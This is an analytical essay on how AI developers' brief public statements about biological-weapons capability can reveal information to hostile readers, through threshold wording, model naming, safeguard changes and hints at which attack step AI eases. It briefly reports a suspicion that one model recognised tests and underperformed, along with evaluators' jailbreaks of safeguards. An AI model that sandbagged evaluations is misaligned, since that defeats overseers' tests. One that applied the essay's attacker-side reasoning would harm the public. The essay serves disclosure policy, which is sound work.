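# What public statements about AI and biological weapons can reveal by inference

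## What can a statement without technical detail give away?

Before releasing a new model, large AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish a verdict, often only a sentence or two in a system card (a report released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards), and withhold much of the evidence. Outside evaluators and government bodies do the same. An attestation is a public statement that reports a verdict on evidence its author does not publish.

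An attestation contains no recipe or laboratory protocol, so perhaps almost nobody can misuse it. But a reader can also learn from the fact that somebody made the statement, and from its date, wording and omissions. The concern here is a hostile reader, someone who reads public statements to learn how to do harm and who also knows everything else that is public.

### One invented sentence

Suppose a developer writes of its new model, M1: "We tested whether M1 can help with biological weapons. We are withholding the results, but we judge that M1 crosses our threshold."

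A reader learns from such a statement that the developer ran a test, which is almost useless to know because major developers routinely assess new models before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes this practice. The reader also learns which model the developer tested, and how useful that is depends on how many other models the reader already suspected were equally capable.

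Public statements can also give quite complete information about who tested a model and when. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, shows that the evaluators received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and issued their final report on 13 November, and that the model was released to the public on 17 November. Readers can infer that the evaluators had eighteen days and that OpenAI had the final report for four days before the launch. This helps them judge how thorough the test was, and it seems to be of little use to an attacker.

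A reader can infer more from the word "threshold". A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a developer or regulator, that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers publish their definitions, so a reader can substitute the definition for the word. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the definitions that six members of this industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in force in May 2025. All six contain some version of the same idea, that the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. With that definition substituted, a reader can infer from the invented sentence that the developer believes M1 gives significant help to non-experts.

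A careful reader would have less confidence in that conclusion, partly because of the baseline. In the definitions of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. A model can exceed a 2021 baseline and still offer nothing beyond what a rival model already offers to everyone, so such a verdict is a poor guide to which model is the most useful today.

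The other is caution. Bengio and colleagues recount how three developers first applied their stronger biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Anthropic had none either, but could not rule out that further testing would produce it. Google DeepMind acted on an early-warning alert. "Crosses our threshold" may therefore mean only "we could not show that it falls short". Later verdicts can be firmer. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination of November 2026 that both models "meet" its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests of the High level and of the Critical level above it. A reader can conclude from the verdict and the headings that OpenAI tested for the Critical level and did not judge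 that the models had reached it.

Last, the reader of the invented sentence learns that the developer thought some information was worth withholding. The implications depend on why developers withhold information.

### Who publishes verdicts, and why they keep the evidence

Developers issue most attestations, and some are very short. In a June 2026 report on one of its models, Anthropic concluded in a single sentence, with some stated uncertainty, that the model gave limited uplift on chemical and biological weapons to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop them. (Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use.) Outside evaluators such as SecureBio and official bodies also publish verdicts. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, provides an example from outside biology. According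 to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the office reported that its investigators had obtained information useful for an attack from each of four named platforms. It did not disclose which platform had given which result, or how the investigators had bypassed the safeguards. More official verdicts may follow. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom, backed by £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

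*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of disclosure for outside reviews of a developer: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. The invented sentence about M1 falls between the second and third levels. Disclosing nothing is least likely to expose anything sensitive, but it leaves the public with no way to hold the developer to account.

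Part of the reason for withholding detail is legal. Governments classify much of the relevant data, particularly on states' use of AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. This problem is worst for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers therefore often use benign proxy tasks, which are harmless but need skills similar to those of a dangerous task, such as making a pharmaceutical. The unpublished material behind an attestation will thus often be scores on harmless tasks, and a hostile reader may be wrong to infer that it includes weapons instructions.

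Developers also worry about information hazards, which are risks that arise because true information is spread and may cause harm or help someone cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) says that a report can increase the risk the evaluation was meant to measure by making people aware of how AI might be misused. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* says that, for the same reason, the Forum publishes on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed the material. The impact statement of *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, acknowledges that publishing such evaluations draws attention to dangerous possibilities. The researchers withheld part of the material and judged that the benefits of publishing the rest outweighed the risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting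 such evaluations, warns that hazards could also arise in areas it does not flag.

Developers withhold some information for commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum lists training data and private test sets among the things to keep confidential, partly because they are proprietary.

Publishing also has benefits. Outsiders trust a result more when they can see how the developer reached it, and other researchers can repeat the study or compare methods. When developers publish little, even honest claims are hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites reports that rate a model "above human average" but omit how expert the humans were. An attestation is a compromise between these benefits and the risks of disclosure.

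For the hostile reader the mixture of motives is a nuisance. A developer might have withheld the M1 results because they were dangerous, or because a lawyer advised it, or because the test set cost a lot to build and the company wants to use it again. From the outside these look alike, so the bare fact of withholding is weak evidence that the results would be of any use to him. (It becomes stronger evidence when a developer usually publishes and suddenly does not, which is the problem of redactions and silence.)

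### Six modes of transfer

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, provides the standard vocabulary for these risks. It sorts them, among other ways, by six modes in which information passes from one person to another.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect, because others then know that the effort is not wasted.

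An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea or fact, even one that is already public. Bostrom's examples include attempts at suppression that backfire, such as Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered a rather dull book and which then became a bestseller. A template hazard arises when people copy a pattern, such as the behavior of a bad role model, sometimes without noticing. An evocation hazard arises because a vivid account of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account leaves dormant.

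The remaining mode is signaling. Bostrom defines a signaling hazard as the risk that words or actions indirectly transmit information about "some hidden quality of the sender". A gift of alms, for example, conveys something about the giver, who may want to look generous to peers as well as help the poor. The M1 sentence fits this strict definition when it reveals, say, that the developer has biosecurity specialists on its staff. But it also reveals something about the result that the developer did not publish. This report therefore uses the term more broadly, for the risk created when an act or statement indirectly reveals something hidden about its source, including what the source has found out. A delayed release or an unusually strict filter can be a signal even if the developer publishes nothing.

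Of the six hazards, attention and signaling matter most for attestations, because neither needs technical content. A statement without technical detail presents no data hazard. The general idea that AI might help with biological weapons has been public for years, so a verdict on M1 adds little to it. A developer can avoid evocation by writing in a dull tone. Other developers might use a published verdict as a template, but they would copy only a way of reporting.

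Bostrom's explanation of the attention hazard also suggests measuring the harm in an attestation by how much searching it saves an adversary. He argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the one that best serves their goals. Anything that narrows the search helps the adversary, even if every remaining option was already public.

### Three hostile readers

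How much searching a statement saves depends on who reads it. Developers already sort attackers by skill when they define their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some definitions separate people with no scientific background, people with a general technical education and people with advanced biology degrees, and that several also consider experts in small groups or in moderately resourced state programmes. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), one level of risk concerns actors of low and moderate skill and the other concerns actors of high skill. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes two levels for Anthropic, one concerning people with basic technical backgrounds and the other a well-resourced team. These distinctions make the thresholds more precise, but they also let a reader learn from a verdict whether people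 like him stand to gain.

For most purposes, it is enough to consider three readers. All three have access to the whole public record, but they differ in what else they know and in what they can do with that record.

A lone novice can use the internet and public AI models, but he cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An expert's verdict makes that judgment for him, so it may change his beliefs a lot, but it changes his ability to act on them much less. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices.

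The organised group has some trained members, some money and some time. It can try several models and compare the answers, so it depends less on anyone else's judgement. It cannot try everything, though, so a hint about where to begin could help it. People who misuse models are not necessarily amateurs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is the company's own account, and "could support" is far from proof of intent, but trained people are clearly among the possible readers.

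The state programme has its own specialists, laboratories and secret results. It can test any model it can get hold of, and it may know more than the developer about what M1 can do. The statement might still interest the programme as a sign of what a foreign company looks for and how seriously it takes the matter, which is a signaling hazard in Bostrom's original sense.

The evidence does not yet justify writing attestations with only expert readers or only novice readers in mind. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or mainly enable novices.

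### When a belief changes a plan

Probability theory offers an exact way to describe how far a statement should move a reader. The prior is the probability that the reader gives to a possibility before reading, and the posterior is the probability he gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the possibility is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects the three:

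posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that M1 would be of real help to him, which gives prior odds of 3 to 7. He then reads that M1 crosses the developer's threshold. The developer would publish that verdict 90 per cent of the time if M1 were a real help, and 30 per cent of the time if it were not, because it treats doubtful cases as crossings. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 9 to 7, a probability of about 56 per cent.

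The result depends heavily on the developer's habits, as the same reader shows when he faces three different developers:

| Developer's habit | Chance of the verdict if M1 helps | Chance of the verdict if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a crossing only on strong evidence | 90% | 5% | 18 | 89% |
| Treats doubtful cases as crossings | 90% | 30% | 3 | 56% |
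| Announces a crossing for nearly every new model | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

In the bottom row, the reader learns nothing because the developer would have made the same statement whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The precautionary verdicts of 2025 matter for this reason. When a developer is quicker to announce a crossing, readers can infer less from the announcement. Unfortunately, this also leaves the public less informed about what the model can do.

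How much a statement reveals also depends on the reader's prior. A state programme that has tested M1 itself might start at 95 per cent, and a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that only to about 98 per cent.

However, a verdict can change a reader's belief without changing his plan. Suppose the first reader, who gives M1 30 per cent, gives a second model, M2, 40 per cent and so intends to start with M2. If the verdict on M1 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, M1 rises to 39 per cent and he still starts with M2. With a ratio of 3, M1 rises to 56 per cent and he switches to M1.

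The test for any attestation is whether it would change what a hostile reader tries next. A verdict might tempt a person who had no plan before, or lead someone to give up on something he was going to try. A reassuring verdict on M2 lowers the reader's estimate of M2 and could send him to M1 just as surely as an alarming verdict on M1.

When both models are public, their order may matter little to a group with plenty of time, because it can try both. The order matters more when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or when the operator of the service watches for misuse and closes accounts, since each attempt then carries some risk of discovery.

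The test is deliberately easy to fail. A "yes" shows only that the statement deserves a closer look, because a reader who switches from M2 to M1 may have switched to the worse model, or may run into the same practical obstacles with either. A "no" is more reassuring, provided that whoever applies the test assumes the reader has everything else that is public, because a sentence that changes nothing by itself may change a good deal when combined with others (the mosaic effect).

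## What follows from naming, or not naming, the model?

A verdict can change a hostile reader's plan only if the reader knows which model it is about. If a developer writes that M1 crosses a threshold, the reader can start with M1 instead of having every current model to try, as he would if the developer had written "one current model".

Other researchers also need the name to repeat the test, customers need it to press for a fix, and a university choosing an AI service needs it to compare the options. GPT-6.2 Astra shows how naming the model helps researchers. As thezvi recounts, OpenAI's own tests found very little biological progress over the previous model, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed. This is a guess, but if each evaluator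 had used its own code name for the model, outsiders could not have seen that the results disagreed or debated why.

However, one model can be released as several products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Similarly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), but OpenAI supplies it only to organisations it has approved.

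A published score may therefore describe a version that the hostile reader cannot get, and so overstate what the public product can do. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards, and its main knowledge scores leave out the questions that the model refused. SecureBio warns that these scores do not describe the help available to ordinary users. OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind-6 and counted every refusal as a correct answer in one score, to estimate the ability that safety training might be hiding.

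### Hosted models and open-weight models

The consequences of naming a model depend on whether its developer can still change it. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can add a filter, retrain the model, close an account or withdraw the service. An open-weight model has published weights that anyone can download and run. The developer can release a safer version later but cannot recall the old copies, and anyone with a copy can switch off its filters or retrain it to refuse less.

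For a hosted model, an evaluator can report a weakness privately, wait for the fix and then publish the model's name. SecureBio did roughly this with GPT-6.2 Astra. In one test, an early variant with its outer filters switched off refused only about 2 per cent of the requests, while earlier models in the same condition had refused all of them. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. SecureBio described the problem publicly on 2 December, so hostile readers learned of a weakness that OpenAI had already fixed.

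Security researchers have long treated software flaws in this way. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra found unknown flaws in widely used systems during tests by the firm Irregular. One affected "a popular mobile operating system", which the article leaves unnamed while responsible disclosure continues. (Few products fit that description, so the omission may not hide much.)

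Hosted safeguards can also become looser. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocks fell by about a further 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic maintains that the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones, and fewer blocks can mean fewer mistakes. But a verdict on a hosted model's safeguards goes out of date, whether it was alarming or reassuring. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and SecureBio now regularly repeats its refusal test on models from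 ten developers. To be useful, a verdict that names a model needs to give the date, the version and the safeguards that were switched on.

A verdict on an open-weight model stays true much longer. If M2 has open weights and an evaluator announces that it gives real help, that will remain true of every copy. Naming M2 benefits the public less because nobody can repair those copies. It may still warn other developers, and companies that offer M2 as a service can add their own filters. The best time for such a verdict is while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

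Naming an open-weight model does not always help attackers more than naming a closed one. A trained group can download every open-weight model and test them all in private, where no operator can notice and close its account, so the name saves the group time but does little to reduce its risk of discovery. Novices gain more from the name because they rely on the evaluator's judgement. The case for withholding the name is strongest when the finding is specific and new and the weights are already public.

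### Public levels as signals

The large developers now routinely publish levels for named models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains the company's two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and at CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was at CB-1 and short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same verdict in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, it again decided that its newest model had not reached CB-2, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 and both GPT-6.2 models as High in biology and chemistry.

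A hostile reader can learn little from these levels about which model to choose. When a company gives the same level to one flagship after another, the level doesn't distinguish between them, and a reader cannot safely compare levels across companies because each uses its own definitions. But a rating of CB-2 or Critical would single out the first model to receive it. thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it is "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold", which in context refers to biology. Readers can take this as a hint about what OpenAI expects of future models, though it might only reflect long planning times.

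The wording used to assign a capability level is a weaker signal. Anthropic wrote that it "judge[s]" Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities but "treat[s]" Opus 5.5 as having them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card used "treat" for a precautionary decision. A reader might conclude that Anthropic was less sure about Opus 5.5, but that might equally be reading too much into a choice of verb.

Anthropic made a more revealing statement in June 2026. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The statement specifies the model, the type of attacker and the direction of the effect. A lone novice would learn little from it, but an organised group could infer that safeguards and restricted access, more than the model's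 own limits, prevent the group from getting significant help.

Because both models are named, a reader can also compare this statement with earlier ones. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. The two statements may not cover the same kinds of weapon, but together they suggest to governments and attackers alike that Anthropic's concern about well-resourced actors grew within four months.

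The June statement also helps explain an inconvenience to ordinary users. Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A biologist whose legitimate question is blocked has some claim to know why, and it would be hard to tell her without saying something about what the model can do.

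A developer can name a model and still disclose almost none of the evidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of inviting two experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce sensitive ideas about biological threats. OpenAI published only the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness" in this kind of work, and withheld the specific findings because they might draw attention to harmful insights. This gives a hostile reader little reason to seek out the model, but the public has to take the verdict on trust.

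### Results without names

Two well-known studies from 2024 withheld the names of the models they used. One was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. Teams played the part of attackers, and the report called their models LLM A and LLM B. RAND summarised the result as no measurable change in the risk of such an attack from the models then available. Participants complained of refusals, vague answers and errors. Since the main finding was the same for the whole generation of models, the names would have been of little use to an attacker. But without them, outside researchers could not rerun the study on the same models or check whether a successor did better. Developers have since replaced that generation several times, so the finding is out of date.

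The other study came from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In May 2024, AISI (2024) published results for five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. On more than 600 private questions in chemistry and biology, the models performed about as well as people with PhD-level training. At the time, Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

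The colours hid only the differences between the five models. AISI reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and a reader can use that finding without knowing the models' names because it is true of every one. AISI also reported that "some" of them would give harmful answers even without a dedicated attempt to get around their safeguards, and the colours concealed which ones. The American audit office's report named four platforms without saying which gave which result, but readers could still tell that all four had failed.

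AISI now names some of the models it tests. Its 2026 blog lists an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it describes as one of the strongest models it has tested on those tasks. AISI reports on safeguards in more general terms. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announces AISI's first trends report, states that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested and that protection "still varies across companies". It also says that the time testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The public can see this trend without an attacker learning which model to target.

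Journalists face the same choice. In April 2026 the New York Times reported that several widely available chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed information about potential biological weapons. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described one whose answers he found chilling. A summary of the story on the news site SFist names neither that chatbot nor its maker. SFist reports that the company added safeguards after Relman's testing, but that he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded in general terms that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. Someone who uses one of these chatbots cannot tell from the summary whether Relman's warning applies to it.

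### How anonymity wears away

Leaving a model unnamed hides its identity only while several models could plausibly fit the description, and a test date reduces that number. In *Our fourth progress report*, AISI disclosed that it ran its colour-coded tests in April 2024 on publicly available frontier models, so anyone can rule out models released after that month. The date was also useful to the public, because without it nobody could tell how old the results were.

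New safeguards can also help a reader identify an unnamed model. In an invented example, an evaluator reports a serious weakness in a model that a reader knows to be one of five, M1 to M5. He considers them equally likely, so he gives M1 a probability of 20 per cent. Within a fortnight, M1's developer announces stronger biological safeguards. The reader thinks the chance of such an announcement was 80 per cent if M1 was the model in the report, and 10 per cent if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The prior odds on M1 were 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are 8 to 4, and the probability rises from 20 to 67 per cent.

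The reader can be more confident that the reported model is M1 if he also knows that the other four developers announced nothing. The developer of the reported model has a 20 per cent chance of announcing nothing in the fortnight, while any other developer has a 90 per cent chance. Assuming that the developers act independently, the evidence favours M1 over each rival by (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 to 1, and the probability that M1 is the reported model rises to 90 per cent.

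The table shows how much searching this saves him if he tries the most likely model first and can recognise the right one.

| What the reader knows | Probability of M1 | Average number of models he tries, if his probabilities are right |
|---|---|---|
| One of five models | 20% | 3.00 |
| M1's developer announced new safeguards | 67% | 1.83 |
| The other four also announced nothing | 90% | 1.25 |
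| The name | 100% | 1.00 |

The result depends on how unusual the clue is. If developers changed their safeguards so often that each had a 40 per cent chance of announcing something in any fortnight, M1's announcement would have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and M1's probability would rise to 33 per cent. The frequent changes of 2026 therefore make an unnamed model somewhat harder to identify. But regular public tests of refusals make unannounced changes visible. SecureBio's charts for October and early November show mostly flat lines, but one model's score for answering benign questions jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent.

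Published scores can reveal which model an anonymised report tested. If the report gives a model's score on a public test to one decimal place, and another publication gives the same score for a named model, the two are probably the same model. The match is not certain, because scores depend on the settings, and the same model could appear in two reports with different scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because the evaluators had switched on web search for that model but not for the ones they compared it with.

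Later publications sometimes reveal within days which model a code name refers to. The evaluator METR referred to models by number in a report on how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, and thezvi soon connected those numbers to a named release. The report was not about biology, and METR may not have intended the numbers to conceal anything. But an author who relies on a code name needs to consider what others will publish afterwards, which the author cannot control.

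### Whom does withholding a name protect?

Critics of anonymity can argue that it mainly protects the developer. In the example above, hiding one model among five adds two attempts on average for a capable attacker, and clues soon reduce that number. The developer avoids embarrassment and pressure from customers until the model is identified. The evaluator may also have a motive to be discreet if it needs the developer's permission to test future models. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the voluntary arrangements in place in May 2024 because AISI could test models only with the companies' agreement.

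One reply is that companies grant access voluntarily and might refuse if they expected to be named whenever a test went badly. The public would then learn nothing, whereas anonymous results at least show how the field as a whole is doing. A second reply is that two extra attempts can matter when each one risks discovery, and that a public warning might draw users to the named product. The Frontier Model Forum also gives advice on naming vulnerable models.

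The reply about access is weaker than it was in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside evaluators test their models before release, and several of the published results name the models. This shows that evaluators can get access without promising permanent anonymity, though the companies might not accept being named in every case, since the findings published so far have mostly been acceptable to them or about problems they had already fixed.

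For hosted models, the better default seems to be to tell the developer privately, allow a fixed time for repairs, and then publish the name. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the name out of the report indefinitely by never finishing the fix. With open weights, there may be no fix to wait for, and an evaluator with a specific and alarming result has a stronger reason to withhold the name. Even then, the evaluator should tell the developer and the relevant authorities, who can act on the name without it being made public.

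## Can a statement point to the step that AI makes easier?

A hostile reader who knows which model to use still has to decide what to use it for. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and a plan fails if any essential step fails. The step that stops a particular group is its bottleneck. The group can get further with M1 only if M1 removes that bottleneck.

A statement therefore reveals information if it identifies the step that AI makes easier, even if it doesn't explain how to carry out that step. Suppose a plan has six hard steps, A to F, and a group knows that M1 makes one of them much easier but not which one. Testing M1 on one step at a time, the group would need 3.5 trials on average to find the right step. At three weeks per trial, that would take ten or eleven weeks, and if the model is hosted, each trial would give the operator another chance to notice. If a statement pointed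 to step B, the group would need only one trial.

One objection is that nobody needs to search like this, because a group could start work and ask M1 for help wherever it gets stuck. That seems right for a group already committed to a plan. The location matters more beforehand, when the group is deciding whether a plan is worth starting or which specialists it has to recruit. A lone novice, who cannot judge M1's answers, could not run the search at all, so a pointer to B would give him something he could not find out for himself. It would also leave him with five other steps that he cannot do. (Whether real attackers use such pointers is a separate question.)

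### How the location slips out

Developers rarely announce that a model helps with a particular step. A reader is more likely to infer it from other parts of the document, such as the definition of the threshold. If a developer defines its threshold as help with the whole path from A to F, a crossing means that the model helps with every step. If help with any one step is enough, a crossing doesn't show which of the six steps the model helps with. But if the threshold concerns only step B, announcing a crossing reveals that the model helps with step B.

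The levels in public use are broad. OpenAI's determination for the GPT-6.2 models, which thezvi quotes, covers biological and chemical capabilities together, so the verdict alone doesn't distinguish between them. Anthropic's CB-2 is a little more specific. Readers could infer from a CB-2 verdict that rare expertise was no longer the obstacle to novel weapons, but they couldn't infer which kind of expertise.

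The names of evaluations can be more specific than the thresholds. In the excerpts from the GPT-6.2 system card that Turner reproduces, the name "lab automation evaluation" describes the skill being tested, while an outsider could guess very little from the names Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench. An opaque name conceals little if an explanation follows, as it does for both of these OpenAI tests. The explanation of Bio-Probe seems harmless, because the test measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, a skill researchers need in every branch of biology.

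The title of a set of tasks is more informative when its score is also published. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of tasks, some with general titles such as World Class Biology and others with titles that name a field. The paper gives separate scores for each set, so a reader can compare how much AI helped in different fields, but this comparison is not fully reliable. On one set the two groups scored about the same, and the researchers suspect that this was because they had given the novices the key published paper. The similar scores therefore don't show that AI is no help in that field.

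Sample questions can reveal more than titles because they show what the evaluators consider difficult. A specialist who reads a question about step B may recognise the exact problem the author had in mind. Evaluators also have an ordinary reason to keep questions private, since people and models can look up the answers. A few of the novices in the study came across full questions from two public sets online. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published.

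The choice of experts can also be a clue. If a developer announces that it has hired three specialists in step B, it reveals which step it was worried about, but consulting "biosecurity experts" does not reveal this. OpenAI invited two experts in "pandemic science" to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but that field covers many disciplines, and most readers would have guessed the subject anyway. The choice of experts is evidence about what the developer tested, but only weak evidence about what it found, because a developer may well consult a specialist when it does not know the answer.

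Finally, if developers fit their safeguards to what each model can do, a reader can infer a model's capabilities from the safeguards they announce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile". Suppose that M1's developer announces a filter for step B. The reader thinks the chance of this was 80 per cent if B is the step that M1 makes easier, and 20 per cent if it is not, because developers also add filters as a precaution. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds on B were 1 to 5, so the posterior odds are 4 to 5. The announcement alone raises the probability of B from 17 to 44 per cent. A filter for all six steps would not reveal which one M1 makes easier, but it would also block more legitimate work.

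### What benign proxy tasks hide

When evaluators replace a dangerous task with a benign proxy, they hide which biological agent they are worried about, and nobody has to handle or describe anything dangerous during the test.

A harmless proxy task may still reveal which skill is being tested. In an account of laboratory work with GPT-5, OpenAI says it used "a benign experimental system" and limited the scope of the task because better biological reasoning has implications for biosecurity. But it also names the laboratory procedure that the model improved, so readers know exactly which skill OpenAI tested. The disclosure probably matters little in this case because the procedure is routine.

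Evaluators cannot easily avoid revealing which skill the dangerous task needs, because they choose a proxy that needs the same one. A proxy that matched the task less closely would conceal the skill better from a hostile reader, but evaluators could also draw less confident conclusions from the result.

Testing many skills at once can reduce the problem. Turner recounts that Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out a simulated project on three benign organisms that would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Readers could not tell from a single overall score where the model did well, but they could from a breakdown by task. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so readers without one could infer less about their own prospects.

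EUREKA-Bench also does not reveal which step AI makes easier, but for a different reason. OpenAI uses it as a proxy for scientific creativity, which OpenAI thinks could open up threats that are hard to anticipate. If the evaluators have no particular step in mind, a reader cannot infer one from the test.

Negative results also give some information about which step AI makes easier. The pandemic experts judged AI weak at a named skill, open-ended "threat ideation", so a reader can rule that skill out. In the six-step example, ruling out one step reduces the average search only from 3.5 trials to 3, so a negative result usually saves much less searching than a positive one.

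### "Certain steps": the Senate testimony of 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) is an early example of a statement that mentions steps without describing them. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee about a six-month study that the company had carried out with biosecurity experts. He wrote that certain steps in using biology to cause harm required specialised knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

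Readers could learn from this that scarce knowledge was an obstacle, that AI had begun to reduce it, and roughly when to expect AI to reduce it further. The forecast may have been most useful to a patient attacker, because it gave him a reason to wait for better models. Amodei did not disclose which steps he meant, how many there were, which biological agents the study considered or how Anthropic had tested the systems. He warned the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings.

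"Certain steps" still meant something to some readers. Members of a trained group have some idea which parts of their work depend on knowledge that is not in textbooks, because they had to learn those parts from other people or by trial and error. They can turn the description into a shortlist, which a novice can't do. But they would probably have tried AI on those steps first anyway, so the testimony seems to have changed little even for them.

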